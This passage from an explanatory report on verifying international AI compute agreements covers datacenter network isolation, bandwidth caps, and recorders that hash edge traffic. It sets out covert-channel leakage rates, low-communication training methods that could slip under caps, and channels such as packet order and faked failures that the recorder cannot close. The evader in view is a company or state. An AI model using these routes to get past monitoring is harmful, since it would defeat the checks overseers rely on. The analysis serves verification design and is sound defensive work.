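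The more chips a network boundary encloses, the more training it can hide. The company could train a small model inside its pod without sending any gradients out. Cankaya points out that Google builds pods of more than 9,000 AI chips, and that a whole frontier training run could fit inside one without sending traffic through recorders on the links between pods. Isolation doesn't prevent such a run, but it forces the company to get the finished model past the recorders or physically carry it out.

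Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar layout to prevent theft. Their main network has no outside connections, and machines with direct access to protected weights sit in smaller enclaves within it, each confined to one building. A developer could therefore adopt much of this layout for its own security, and a verifier could build on it. The proposal is only a version 0.1 draft, and it leaves open whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state.

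### Leakage without a cable

Researchers have sent data out of computers with no network connection by using the radio waves, sound and heat they give off and changes in the power they draw. In April 2026, Cankaya judged the risk to AI datacenters negligible if operators take basic precautions. One of the fastest demonstrations he found used radio signals from a computer's memory to send about 1,000 bits per second over 3 metres and about 100 over 7 metres in a laboratory. Many of the other demonstrations relied on parts that GPU servers lack, such as loudspeakers.

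The MIRI post, also by Cankaya, followed in May with much higher figures. It covers faster radio experiments as well as devices that a state might build and hide for the purpose. The table shows how long each channel would take to send out a model with 70 billion one-byte weights.

| Channel | Equipment | Bits per second | Time to send the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field through a metal cage, 1.5 m | Ordinary parts | 40 | 440 years | MIRI |
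| Radio from memory, 7 m | Ordinary parts | 100 | 180 years | Cankaya |
| Radio from memory, 3 m | Ordinary parts | 1,000 | 18 years | Cankaya |
| Power line | Ordinary parts | 1,000 | 18 years | MIRI |
| Radio from memory, through 15 cm of concrete | Ordinary parts | 100,000 | 65 days | MIRI |
| Ultrasound in air, 6 m | Purpose-built | 180,000 | 36 days | MIRI |
| Radio from memory, at point-blank range | Ordinary parts | 300,000 | 22 days | MIRI |
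| Power line | Purpose-built | At least 2 million | 3 days or less | MIRI |
| Vibration through 6 cm of steel | Purpose-built | 17 million | 9 hours | MIRI |

Neither post gives a rate for heat, but both treat it as far too slow to matter. The experiments took place in laboratories, and a signal may be harder to pick out among hundreds of servers. However, a prover could use many machines or cables at once.

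MIRI aims to limit leakage to a few thousand bits per second, because stopping it completely would cost far more. At 5,000 bits per second, leaking the 70-billion-weight model would take more than three years. Leaking the gradients from a single training step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per weight, would take about 41 years.

The limit is less reassuring for serving. Cankaya estimates that a 100,000-GPU cluster produces about 100 million tokens (word fragments) per second, and that smuggling out 0.1% of them would take 1.6 to 3.2 million bits per second. The cluster contains about 390 pods of 256 GPUs. If each pod leaked 5,000 bits per second, the total would be nearly 2 million, which is within that range. The verifier would therefore need a limit for the whole building as well as for each pod.

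Short answers are even harder to stop. A page of 3,000 characters takes 24 seconds to send at 1,000 bits per second and four minutes at 100. A prover seeking one weapon design or attack plan from an approved model might need only one page, although it would have to get the question in unnoticed. Limits on leakage therefore protect much better against weight theft and large-scale secret serving than against a few valuable questions.

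### Suppressing the leaks

The defences follow from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the rate in bits per second, B the width of the frequency band in hertz, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. The verifier can lower C by weakening the signal or adding noise. To hold a band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, it has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

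MIRI's example design combines shielding, jamming and monitoring. A sheet-metal enclosure surrounds a unit of eight racks, and more metal sheets separate the racks. Cables, air and water pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends. A jammer inside the enclosure fills the radio band with noise, and a sensor monitors for other signals. Because the verifier generates the noise, it can subtract the noise from what the sensor receives, or pause the jammer at moments the prover can't predict. If the prover transmitted at higher power to overcome the noise, the sensor would pick up the signal.

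Power lines need filters that let the mains current through and block higher-frequency signals. Commercial filters leave a gap at low frequencies, and MIRI calculates that 10,000 to 67,000 bits per second could pass through it on each cable. A unit has 64 such cables, so the total could reach 4.3 million bits per second. Adding noise that only the verifier can subtract would reduce the rate on each cable to tens of bits per second.

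Blocking sound requires simpler measures. The racks stand apart on mounts that absorb vibration, and the cooling water falls through air inside a transparent tank, which breaks the path sound would take through the water. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone tried to drill up from a tunnel.

These plans come from a three-week research project, and according to the post, states would probably want to build and attack a prototype before relying on them. MIRI's suggestion to deter cheating by keeping the sensors' full sensitivity secret also conflicts with the rest of the scheme, because Cankaya's system overview lets the prover check that the sensors work as specified. A prover that can examine a sensor closely may learn what the sensor can't detect.

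### What separation costs

The parts for MIRI's design would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack unit, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers make the power filters to order and their bulk price is unknown. Labour and lost equipment could cost much more than the parts. The estimate leaves out guards, and destroying ten racks in one inspection would cost about $40 million at MIRI's price of $4 million per rack.

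Separate networks also need their own switches, network cards and cables, and spare capacity on one can't relieve congestion on another. Separating the networks in an existing datacenter would mean replacing shared equipment while customers depend on it. Cankaya considers replacing switches with versions that keep the networks apart, but expects operators to prefer adding recorders to existing cables because this disrupts the datacenter less.

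Isolation limits how an operator can use its chips. For example, a company with two isolated pods can't combine them for a large job at short notice. Thiergart and colleagues propose sending large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks, and acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible.

Inspection may be the hardest burden for a prover to accept. Inspectors who trace cables and open servers would learn how a developer builds its clusters, and they could plant devices. The SL5 draft would let only the most thoroughly vetted staff enter the protected areas without an escort, but a verification agreement would have to let a rival's inspectors into those same areas.

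## Bandwidth caps between groups of chips

A bandwidth cap limits how fast pods of chips can exchange data with the outside. The links stay fast enough to carry customers' prompts and the model's answers, but are too slow for the gradients that pods would need to exchange in a large training run. Removing the links entirely would also stop pods from training a model together, but they could then no longer serve customers.

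The verifier only has to know that no more than the agreed amount of traffic can pass, so the traffic can stay encrypted. Of the questions that Baker and colleagues separate, a cap helps answer only whether known chips are doing undeclared work.

### From fixed sets to retrofitted limits

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, introduced the idea in January 2024 under the name "fixed set". A fixed set is a small number of chips with fast links to each other and only slow links to anything else, which limits how many chips can work together. Their paper was about export control, and its subtitle, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to exempting chips from two controlled categories. The US government had already tried a cruder rule, based on the interconnect speed in a single chip's specification. According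 to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials dropped interconnect speed from the export criteria in 2023 because it had proved too easy to get around.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how chips could enforce a fixed set themselves. Each chip would accept fast connections only from others in its set, test for unauthorised changes and stop working if it found any. Because chips in large clusters fail regularly, the set would need a secure way to admit replacements. In a more flexible version, every chip has a cryptographic identity, and a regulator can raise or lower the number of other chips each one may exchange data with. The chips could encrypt everything they send, and the regulator would ration the decryption keys. Network cards and switches are poorly suited to enforcing this limit because each has information only about the devices directly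 connected to it, but they could limit bytes much more easily.

Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chip to the network equipment so that it would work with chips already in use. In their design, a physical switch on each group's external link allows either 1 megabit per second, which is 125 kilobytes per second (kB/s), or a standard 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors and cameras can check the switch's position without access to code, data or weights. Governments could easily relax the limit if large training runs became acceptable, but a government that left the agreement could restore its fast links just as easily.

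### How much a cap slows training

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the bandwidth used in training DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a full set of gradients is about 1.34 terabytes (TB). In ordinary training, each copy of the model sends and receives that much at every step. If a step takes about ten seconds, each copy uses roughly 260 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions.

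For serving, they assume that each GPU handles up to 10,000 tokens per second and that a token takes two bytes. A group of 72 GPUs then needs

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s),

which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the training traffic. If a cap held the group to 1 MB/s, sending one set of gradients would take 1.34 million seconds, or about 15 days, instead of fitting into a ten-second step.

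However, 1.4 MB/s exceeds the same paper's proposed limit of 1 MB/s. A 72-GPU group working at that rate would have to compress its text or negotiate a higher limit, and the company's pod of 256 GPUs would need about 5 MB/s. A cap therefore has to account for the group's size. Compression could help a good deal, since Scher and Thiergart expect it can shrink tokens from 17 bits each to less than one bit.

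Scher and Thiergart chose their own, stricter cap by considering how far a determined evader could reduce training traffic. They started with Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 GPUs, where training needs 131 GB/s in each direction and serving needs about 85 kB/s. If the evader made each exchange 100 times smaller and exchanged data 100 times less often, training would need only 13.1 MB/s. A cap of 125 kB/s would still make that run about 100 times slower.

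*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, sets the cap 1,000 times higher, at 125 MB/s for a rack of 72 GPUs. Lucid wants the cap to be at least twice the bandwidth that the heaviest legitimate mix of text and images would use, so that an honest operator never notices it.

The table applies these three caps to DeepSeek-R1. The last column assumes an evader who compresses the gradients by a factor of 100, exchanges them once every 100 ten-second steps, and keeps computing during the transfer.

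| Cap per group | Proposed by | One full exchange | One compressed exchange | Slowdown for this evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kB/s | Scher and Thiergart | 124 days | 30 hours | About 107 times |
| 1 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 15.5 days | 3.7 hours | About 13 times |
| 125 MB/s | Lucid Computing | 3 hours | Under 2 minutes | None |

Nobody has shown that an evader could do this well with a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart multiplied the savings from separate experiments, and the 117-fold compression they cite came from fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model), not from training a new one. But the table shows that a cap well below what ordinary training needs may have no effect on training methods that need less bandwidth.

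### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs. An ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the two machines. Their software recorded the bytes and packets that crossed the link, the traffic between GPUs within each machine, and the running total of bytes sent.

The forbidden work was fine-tuning two language models across all four GPUs. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, which uses all its weights for every token, and a small version of Mixtral, which uses only some of its experts for each token. Both runs divided the model's weights among the GPUs, so the machines had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. Traffic between the machines averaged 2 to 3 GB/s.

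The permitted work was serving three models. Llama 2 70B answered text requests, Stable Diffusion XL generated images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a third model made five-second videos. Serving text used about 10 kB/s between the machines. Images used the most bandwidth, with bursts of about 700 kB/s, while video used less because each clip took so long to compute. These results ease Scher and Thiergart's concern that a cap might force some groups to handle text only.

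The researchers used these results to choose two alarm thresholds: a sustained rate of 1 MB/s and a total of 2 GB in an hour. They also concluded that 1 MB/s would work as a hard limit, because the training runs could not finish in a reasonable time at that rate.

The limits leave little margin for images. The text and image tests used one request every two seconds, and a machine that generated twice as many images would probably exceed 1 MB/s. Even 700 kB/s, sustained for an hour, would add up to 2.5 GB and set off the second alarm. The researchers recommend adjusting the limit to the type of content and the number of requests, which requires the prover to disclose something about its business.

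The monitor took a sample every 15 seconds, and the graphs show five-minute averages. A gradient exchange on a fast link can finish in milliseconds, so the recordings don't show the timing of training steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that an evader might send short bursts between samples and avoid the rate alarm until the hourly total exposed the traffic. A hard cap avoids this problem because it limits the data whether or not anyone samples it.

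### A training run that rarely communicates

The researchers also tried DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then average their changes since the last exchange and continue from the result. In the test, each machine trained its copy of Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps between exchanges.

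Total traffic between the machines fell from over 10 TB in the ordinary run to about 100 GB. The link was idle most of the time, but each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, which triggered the alarm set at 1 MB/s.

This evader did not try to hide the spikes. If the machines had spread the same 100 GB evenly at 1 MB/s, the transfer would have taken about 28 hours, compared with about an hour and a half for the ordinary run. The cap would still have slowed training by a factor of roughly 20. If the evader had also compressed the exchanges by a factor of 100, only 1 GB would have crossed the link, and the run would have stayed within both thresholds with almost no loss of speed.

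The experiment is too small to settle how caps would work in a real datacenter. The text model fit on one machine, so the test did not cover serving a model across dozens of GPUs in several machines. It also left out the transfer of cached results, the varied experiments that take up much of a developer's computing, and other uses of AI chips such as weather simulation. The monitor ignored the management network. The results support the basic claim that ordinary training sends vastly more data between machines than simple serving does, but they are little help in choosing the right limit for the company's pod.

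Server manufacturers also recommend more bandwidth between servers for training than for running models. In a server design that Cisco describes for Lenovo machines, the network cards for traffic between GPU servers are optional if the servers only run models. For training and fine-tuning, Cisco recommends at least 200 gigabits per second for each GPU.

### Where to put the limiter

In the July experiment, the monitor was a program running on the prover's own machines, a version Sarbakysh and Moskvin call "trivially spoofable". They see it as a cheap way for a company to build confidence within one country, since engineers could install it in a few weeks without buying hardware. But a rival state would want the limit somewhere the prover can't change it.

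A data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, could enforce such a cap. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit bandwidth for each tray, a removable unit of a rack that holds a few GPUs. The firm's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports measurements of how fast such cards can fingerprint traffic. Commercial DPUs already run network functions separately from the server. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes routing software that runs on the card's own cores. AMD's Salina card has a mode in which it sits in the path of the traffic, takes only power from the server, and needs no driver or monitoring program there.

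A limit on such a card would survive a change to the server's operating system. But staff manage the AMD card over the network, so the verifier has to know who can log in to it and which firmware it runs. The verifier also has to trust the card's maker. Each of the pod's 256 scale-out ports would need a limiter unless inspectors disconnected that port. If the trays in a rack also share a scale-up network, limiting the network cards would not limit traffic on that faster network.

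Lucid would instead put a separate traffic shaper at the point where a group's external link leaves the group. The shaper only has to count and delay bytes, so engineers could build it from ordinary networking parts. Lucid suggests that each side could supply a shaper and connect the two in series. The stricter shaper would then set the speed, and the prover would have to defeat the verifier's shaper even if it controlled its own. The verifier's shaper could still cut customers off from the group, either through a fault or because the verifier intended it, so the prover would want to inspect it and keep a replacement ready.

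The simplest limiter is a slow cable with slow ports at both ends. It has no firmware to attack, but Scher and Thiergart note that ordinary Ethernet cables typically carry at least 1 gigabit per second, which equals Lucid's cap and is 1,000 times their own cap. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had altered the approved parts to run faster.

| Place | What the verifier must trust | Main weakness |
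|---|---|---|
| Program on the server | The prover's operating system and its list of links | The prover can change the limit or the report |
| Network card | The card's maker, its firmware and whoever manages it | Every card in the group needs the limit |
| Separate device | Its own device, and the inspection of the cables | Any path that bypasses the device |
| Slow cable | The inspection of the cable and its ports | Standard speeds exceed the strictest caps |

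Wherever the limiters are, the prover doesn't have to defeat all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* points out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate. One fast hidden link per group would be enough, because the chips in each group can combine their gradients before sending them and distribute the result afterwards.

Independent testers have not yet attacked these devices. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes planned tests in which a government-funded institute would choose the attacks without showing them to Lucid beforehand. One target is to detect traffic above an approved threshold, and the plan requires negative results to be published.

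### Loading a model through a slow link

A group of chips has to receive a model's weights before it can serve the model. At Scher and Thiergart's cap, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. In the July experiment, loading even the small test models pushed traffic above 1 MB/s.

Scher and Thiergart propose opening the fast link briefly, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, a full set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would pass through in 27 seconds, so a prover could use the opening to synchronise a secret training run. With ten-second steps, the groups would train separately for about 17,000 steps between openings. DiLoCo matched ordinary training with 500 separate steps on a model of 150 million weights, but a later test on a model of 1.1 billion weights gave worse results at 500 steps than at 125. An interval of 17,000 steps would probably make the results much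 worse, though nobody seems to have tested it under these conditions.

Loading only requires data to flow in, whereas groups of chips that train together must also send their changes out. A limiter that lifted only the incoming cap would therefore allow loading but block joint training. Scher and Thiergart already recommend separate limits for each direction, because a model that writes long answers produces output slowly.

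Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest two other remedies. The verifier could judge the average over a long period and tolerate a rare burst. This is easy to arrange, but an evader could use the same burst. Or the prover could first copy the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the rules allow this model and then pass it on at full speed. This closes most of the gap and lets the verifier know which model entered the group. But the server would hold the prover's most valuable secret, and both sides would have to trust it, so the cap would lose some of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

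### Training methods designed for slow links

Many developers want to reduce communication anyway so that they can train one model across several distant datacenters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, as a method that may need even less bandwidth than the one they tested. It exchanges different parts of the model at different times while the chips continue computing. This would flatten the spikes that revealed the DiLoCo run, so a verifier would have to rely on the cap rather than on an alarm for bursts.

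Another approach, pipeline parallelism, places successive layers of the model in different groups. Each group then sends the next one intermediate results for every token, and the groups don't need to exchange gradients for the whole model. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 groups arranged this way could process only 12.5 tokens per second under their cap, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, whereas Llama 3.1 405B trained at about 2.6 million tokens per second. At Lucid's higher cap, the same assumptions would allow 1.25 million, nearly half of Llama's rate. Ryabinin and colleagues have trained a model of about a billion weights in a pipeline over links of 500 megabits per second, half of what Lucid would allow.

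Lucid therefore adds a second obstacle, a router that assigns each incoming request to a random group. Groups can't contact each other directly, so results sent from one group would reach the group holding the model's next layers only about once in 100 attempts. Lucid also limits the memory in each group to what serving requires. A single training copy of a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size each group is built to serve, would need the memory of 36 to 71 groups. Lucid estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as long as on an unrestricted cluster. An AI research tool generated the analysis behind this estimate, and Lucid has not yet built the system or let anyone attack it.

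These obstacles are less effective against training smaller models. DeepSeek-R1 would need 5.4 TB by Lucid's figure of 8 bytes of training data per weight. Each group has 13.5 TB of fast memory, so it could hold a complete copy of the model. With DiLoCo, every group would need the same averaged update, so it would hardly matter which group the router chose. Lucid acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models below the current frontier and for entirely new training methods.

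### Reinforcement learning and small adapters

Caps work best against pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes successful attempts more likely. As Sarbakysh and Moskvin note, most of the computation in reinforcement learning is serving (running the model to produce attempts), and only a small amount is conventional training. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 of a similar shift, in which generating synthetic training text would account for most of the computation used in training.

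Suppose the company's pod generates attempts and a hidden cluster trains on them. The text leaving the pod takes up no more bandwidth than answers to customers, so the cap slows only the return of the updated weights. At one byte per weight, a full copy of DeepSeek-R1 would take nearly eight days to arrive at 1 MB/s, so the pod would mostly be using an outdated model. A fast opening every 48 hours would cut that delay to two days, which is another reason to check what passes through it.

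With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, even this delay nearly disappears. An adapter one-thousandth the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take up about 1.3 GB and cross a 1 MB/s link in 22 minutes. Several groups could also train such an adapter together. If they exchanged it once every 500 ten-second steps, their traffic would average less than 0.3 MB/s, below both of the July experiment's thresholds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave the effect of reinforcement learning and LoRA to future work. An agreement that aimed to stop all improvement of existing models could not depend on a cap alone.

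A cap also does not affect training that stays inside one group. Xu and colleagues estimate that 72 B200 GPUs would need more than 18 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, but the same GPUs could train a much smaller model or fine-tune a large one. Caps restrict less training as manufacturers build larger groups.

### Serving across several racks

The contrast between training and serving holds only if each group can answer a request by itself. If an operator splits Llama 3.1 405B between two groups, the link between them must carry an intermediate result of about 32 kB for each token, instead of two bytes. A 1 MB/s link could then carry only about 30 tokens per second, far too few for a commercial service.

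Operators who use some machines to process prompts and others to generate answers need even more bandwidth, because they transfer cached results from every layer of the model. Even at 32 kB per token, the cache for a 10,000-token prompt would take more than five minutes to cross the link. The operator would have to place both kinds of machine in the same group or ask for a higher cap. A higher cap would give the verifier the same problem as with images, but worse, because a link fast enough for cache transfers would also support many kinds of low-communication training.

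Lucid's random router also increases the computation such services need, because it sends successive messages in a conversation to different groups, and the new group usually has to process the whole conversation again. Groups also lose their internet access. To search the web or run a program, a model has to send a request to software outside the group, which performs the task and submits the result as a new prompt. Lucid predicts that developers of ordinary text services could adapt with modest changes, but that researchers who debug models interactively or install software as they work would find the restrictions much more disruptive.

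## Recording traffic at the datacenter's edge

A bandwidth cap would let an undeclared model's answers through as easily as the declared model's. To tell the two apart, the verifier needs a traffic record that the company can't alter afterwards.

Cankaya recommends recording at the datacenter's edge first, because every instruction and result has to cross it if the building has no other connection to the outside. Edge traffic is also light enough to record completely, and it tolerates delay. A served model usually takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so customers would hardly notice if a recorder delayed their data by a few milliseconds. The links between GPUs tolerate much less delay.

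Cankaya and colleagues designed a recorder, the Secure Gateway Device, to make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

### A packet's path through the device

Suppose the pod answers a customer with the word "Hello". The packet carrying this reply travels from a GPU machine through the datacenter's internal network towards the servers that encrypt traffic for the internet. The Secure Gateway Device sits just before those servers, where the text is still readable, so the company can't use their encryption to hide outgoing data from the device.

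Inside the device, the packet enters an active warden, a processor that rewrites traffic instead of only copying it. The company could hide information in the fields of each packet's header that the sender can fill more or less freely, such as certain port numbers and the number from which a connection starts counting its data. At 1,000 connections per second, even one hidden bit per connection would add up to about 10 megabytes a day.

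The warden sets some of these fields to a fixed value, such as zeros for unused padding. It fills others with random numbers, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack a customer's connection. It keeps a table of the old and new values so that replies still reach the right program. The table takes about 200 bytes per connection, or 40 megabytes for 200,000 simultaneous connections.

The warden also holds packets in a buffer, for example 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule at the link's full speed. This removes most of the information that the company could hide in the packets' timing. The warden converts the incoming light into bits and sends them out as new light, which also removes signals hidden in the original light, such as changes in polarisation.

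A second processor hashes the packet's contents, usually together with those of other packets. It leaves out the headers, which the warden has rewritten and which operators rarely keep. Only the hash goes to the verifier, over a separate fibre, while the packet continues to the customer. Incoming prompts take the same path in reverse. A large site would probably spread the work over many devices, perhaps one per pod, so that none has to track too many connections.

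The best position for the device depends on where the company decrypts its traffic. According to Cankaya, providers often decrypt prompts at sites closer to their customers, so the prompts may already be plain text when they reach the building. Cankaya and colleagues, however, expect them to arrive encrypted, so they place the device behind the servers that decrypt them. If the company also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device can hash the encrypted data, and the company has to keep the keys for later checks. Trusted execution environments make this harder because they can hide the keys even from the machine's operator, so the company might have to switch off that protection on the recorded links.

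### How each side checks the other's processors

The warden and the hash processor are both chips, so either side could suspect the other of tampering with them. According to Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have failed. A network tap isn't simple either, because it needs a complex signal processor to turn light into bits.

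The Secure Gateway Device avoids the problem by letting each side watch what the other's chips receive and send. Optical splitters copy the light on the fibres between the processors. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep the observer from sending anything back. Neither component contains transistors or software. Splitters for fast links are already on sale. Crook and Carpenter's *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules* describes a range made by the glass company Corning.

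| Part | Who has to trust it | What the other side might fear | How the other side checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | Neither side | Hidden messages in headers, or altered contents | Both sides compare the traffic before and after the warden |
| Hash processor | Verifier | Leaks of the prover's data | The prover receives a copy of every hash and recomputes it |
| Re-timer on the hash link | Prover | Altered or missing hashes | The verifier compares what enters and leaves the re-timer |
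| Random-number devices | Each side trusts its own | Numbers chosen to carry a message | Each side commits to its number before seeing the other's |

If the verifier's hash processor sent out pieces of customers' text instead of hashes, the company would notice when it recomputed the hashes. The processor could still leak information by sending correct hashes slightly early or late. To prevent this, the company adds its own re-timer, which passes the hashes on at fixed intervals, and the verifier watches the output to check that the re-timer hasn't changed them.

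The warden's random numbers need similar protection. If the company chose them, it could use them to carry a message out, and if the verifier did, it could predict them and interfere with customers' connections. So the two sides generate the numbers together with a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. After exchanging hashes, both devices reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the company picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each must choose its number before it sees the other's.

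The devices generate these numbers in bulk beforehand, so generating them doesn't delay packets. The warden must use the numbers in strict order, and each side can check whether it has. But the verifier's device also holds the upcoming numbers, so it must have no unmonitored way to send them out of the building.

A splitter reveals misconduct but doesn't prevent it, so a faulty or hostile warden could still cut the pod off from its customers. Cankaya estimates that a pod producing 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million earns $100,000 a day, so the company would want spare devices ready to take over.

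### How much traffic there is and what recording costs

Cankaya bases his estimate for a 256-GPU pod on published figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which uses some machines to process prompts and others to generate answers. Each eight-GPU machine that generates answers produces about 14,800 tokens per second. At DeepSeek's ratio of the two types, 26 of the pod's 32 machines would generate answers, for a total of about 385,000 tokens per second.

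Many services send each token as soon as it is ready, inside a standard package that lists the model's name, the time and other details. In OpenAI's format, the package for the single word "Hello" is 228 characters long, which Cankaya rounds up to 250 bytes. The pod then sends

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

A pod of about 256 GPUs would send about 0.8 Gb/s, which an ordinary 10 Gb/s network card could handle easily. Nearly all of this traffic is packaging around the tokens, which alone would take less than 1 megabyte per second at two bytes each. A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such pods and would send about 600 Gb/s.

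Real edge traffic also includes file transfers and administrators' sessions. Cankaya had no data on how much traffic these add, so he multiplied the total by 100, to 60,000 Gb/s, before pricing the parts. He calculated that processing this traffic would take 150 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture). Each FPGA handles 400 Gb/s and needs two transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals.

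| Parts | Number | Assumed price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGAs | 150 | $5,000 | $750,000 |
| Transceivers | 300 | $450 | $135,000 |
| All parts | | | $885,000 |

That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 1, a 200,000-GPU site built by xAI. The cost figures for the system come from its designers and cover only parts. Guards, inspections, spare devices and the processors each side uses to check the other would add to the cost. Even if the full system cost 50 times as much as the parts, it would still come to about 0.5% of the price of the site.

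Serving images instead of text would not change the result much. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image model produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model. That amount is comparable to the packaging that already makes up most of the estimate for text.

### What could still get through

The device can't remove every opportunity to hide information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much would remain.

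| Channel | Estimated capacity | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits per second on a 100 Gb/s link | Send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high; no figure given | Send the connections' packets in a fixed order |
| Faked failures | About 1,250 bits per day for 200,000 GPUs | Investigate unusual failure rates, or add artificial failures |

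Packet order is the most serious of the three, because the company controls all the connections leaving the building. Most earlier researchers considered only one connection at a time, so they overlooked much of the information that packet order can carry. If packets had to leave in a fixed order and at a constant rate, the company could pass information mainly by choosing when connections open and close, which happens far less often than sending a packet.

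The estimate of how much data faked failures could carry starts from Meta's training of Llama 3, where 16,384 GPUs had 419 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. Each answer cut short could carry at most 13 bits, which adds up to roughly 150 characters of text a day. The failure rate for serving may be different, but the team found no published figures for it.

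Equipment readings could also carry hidden data, because the verifier can't calculate what a temperature sensor should have shown. Cankaya measures the risk by multiplying the number of unpredictable bits in each message by the number of messages. If each of the pod's 256 GPUs reports its temperature once a second, and the last four bits of each reading are unpredictable, the readings could hide 1,024 bits per second. One reading a minute would reduce this to 17 bits per second, and rounding the temperatures would reduce it further.

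Cankaya guesses that such rules could hold the total for a 100,000-GPU site to around 100 bits per second, and calls testing this figure the most important open question about edge recording. The company could hide far more data in the wording of the model's answers, and only re-running the work can limit this.

Incoming traffic is much less constrained. Customers can write whatever they like, so the company could disguise instructions for secret work as ordinary prompts. An operator that accepts video uploads could hide even more data in them, possibly enough to bring in new model weights. The warden could in theory reword prompts or add faint noise to images, but this might make the service worse, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it to later research.

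### What the prover keeps and what the verifier can learn

To answer challenges, the company has to store its traffic for as long as the agreement requires. At the rate estimated above, the pod would produce about 3 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues assume €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, so one copy of a year's traffic would need about 108 drives costing €54,000. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, they calculate that a year's traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes and cost €22.5 million to store, which they put at under 1% of the site's cost. Compressing the traffic would reduce the storage needed, as would storing only the tokens and rebuilding the packaging when needed.

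Privacy and security may be bigger problems than the drives themselves. Some AI services promise to delete customers' conversations immediately, which they could not do under this scheme. Privacy law may also limit how long a company can keep such records, and a complete archive would be an attractive target for thieves.

The company also needs an index showing which prompts and answers each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave the building one after the other. The first hash covers the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the company has to supply both conversations and the exact point in the second answer where the hash's coverage ends. Covering more packets with each hash means fewer hashes to store but more work to repeat for each check. If a single hash covered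 a month of traffic, the company would have to re-run a month of work to check it.

The verifier never receives the text but might be able to guess it. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a predictable package, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and read every answer. Longer groups of tokens are much harder to guess. The designers assume a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining, which can compute 200 trillion hashes per second. In a month, it could try every sequence of three tokens and about a third of all sequences of four.

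Real sentences are easier to guess than random tokens. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, the same chip could recover sequences of nearly seven tokens. Recovering a ten-token sequence would take it about 160 million years. The designers therefore recommend at least ten tokens per package, or one hash for every 100 packets. A stock phrase, such as a model's standard refusal, might still be recognisable if a hash covered only that phrase.

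Unpredictable details in the package, such as an exact time or a random identifier, would also make guessing harder, but the company could use them to hide information. Hashing packets in larger groups protects the customers' text without adding that risk. It also reduces the verifier's storage for the pod from about 390 terabytes a year, with one hash per packet, to about 4 terabytes, with one hash per 100 packets.

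### Precedents in finance and classified networks

Stock exchanges already record fast network traffic that some participants would like to hide. Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, uses dozens of FPGA-based devices from the network equipment maker Arista to capture and timestamp the traffic of traders whose computers are in its datacenter. Regulators in Europe and the United States require accurate records of this kind and use them against traders who manipulate the market.

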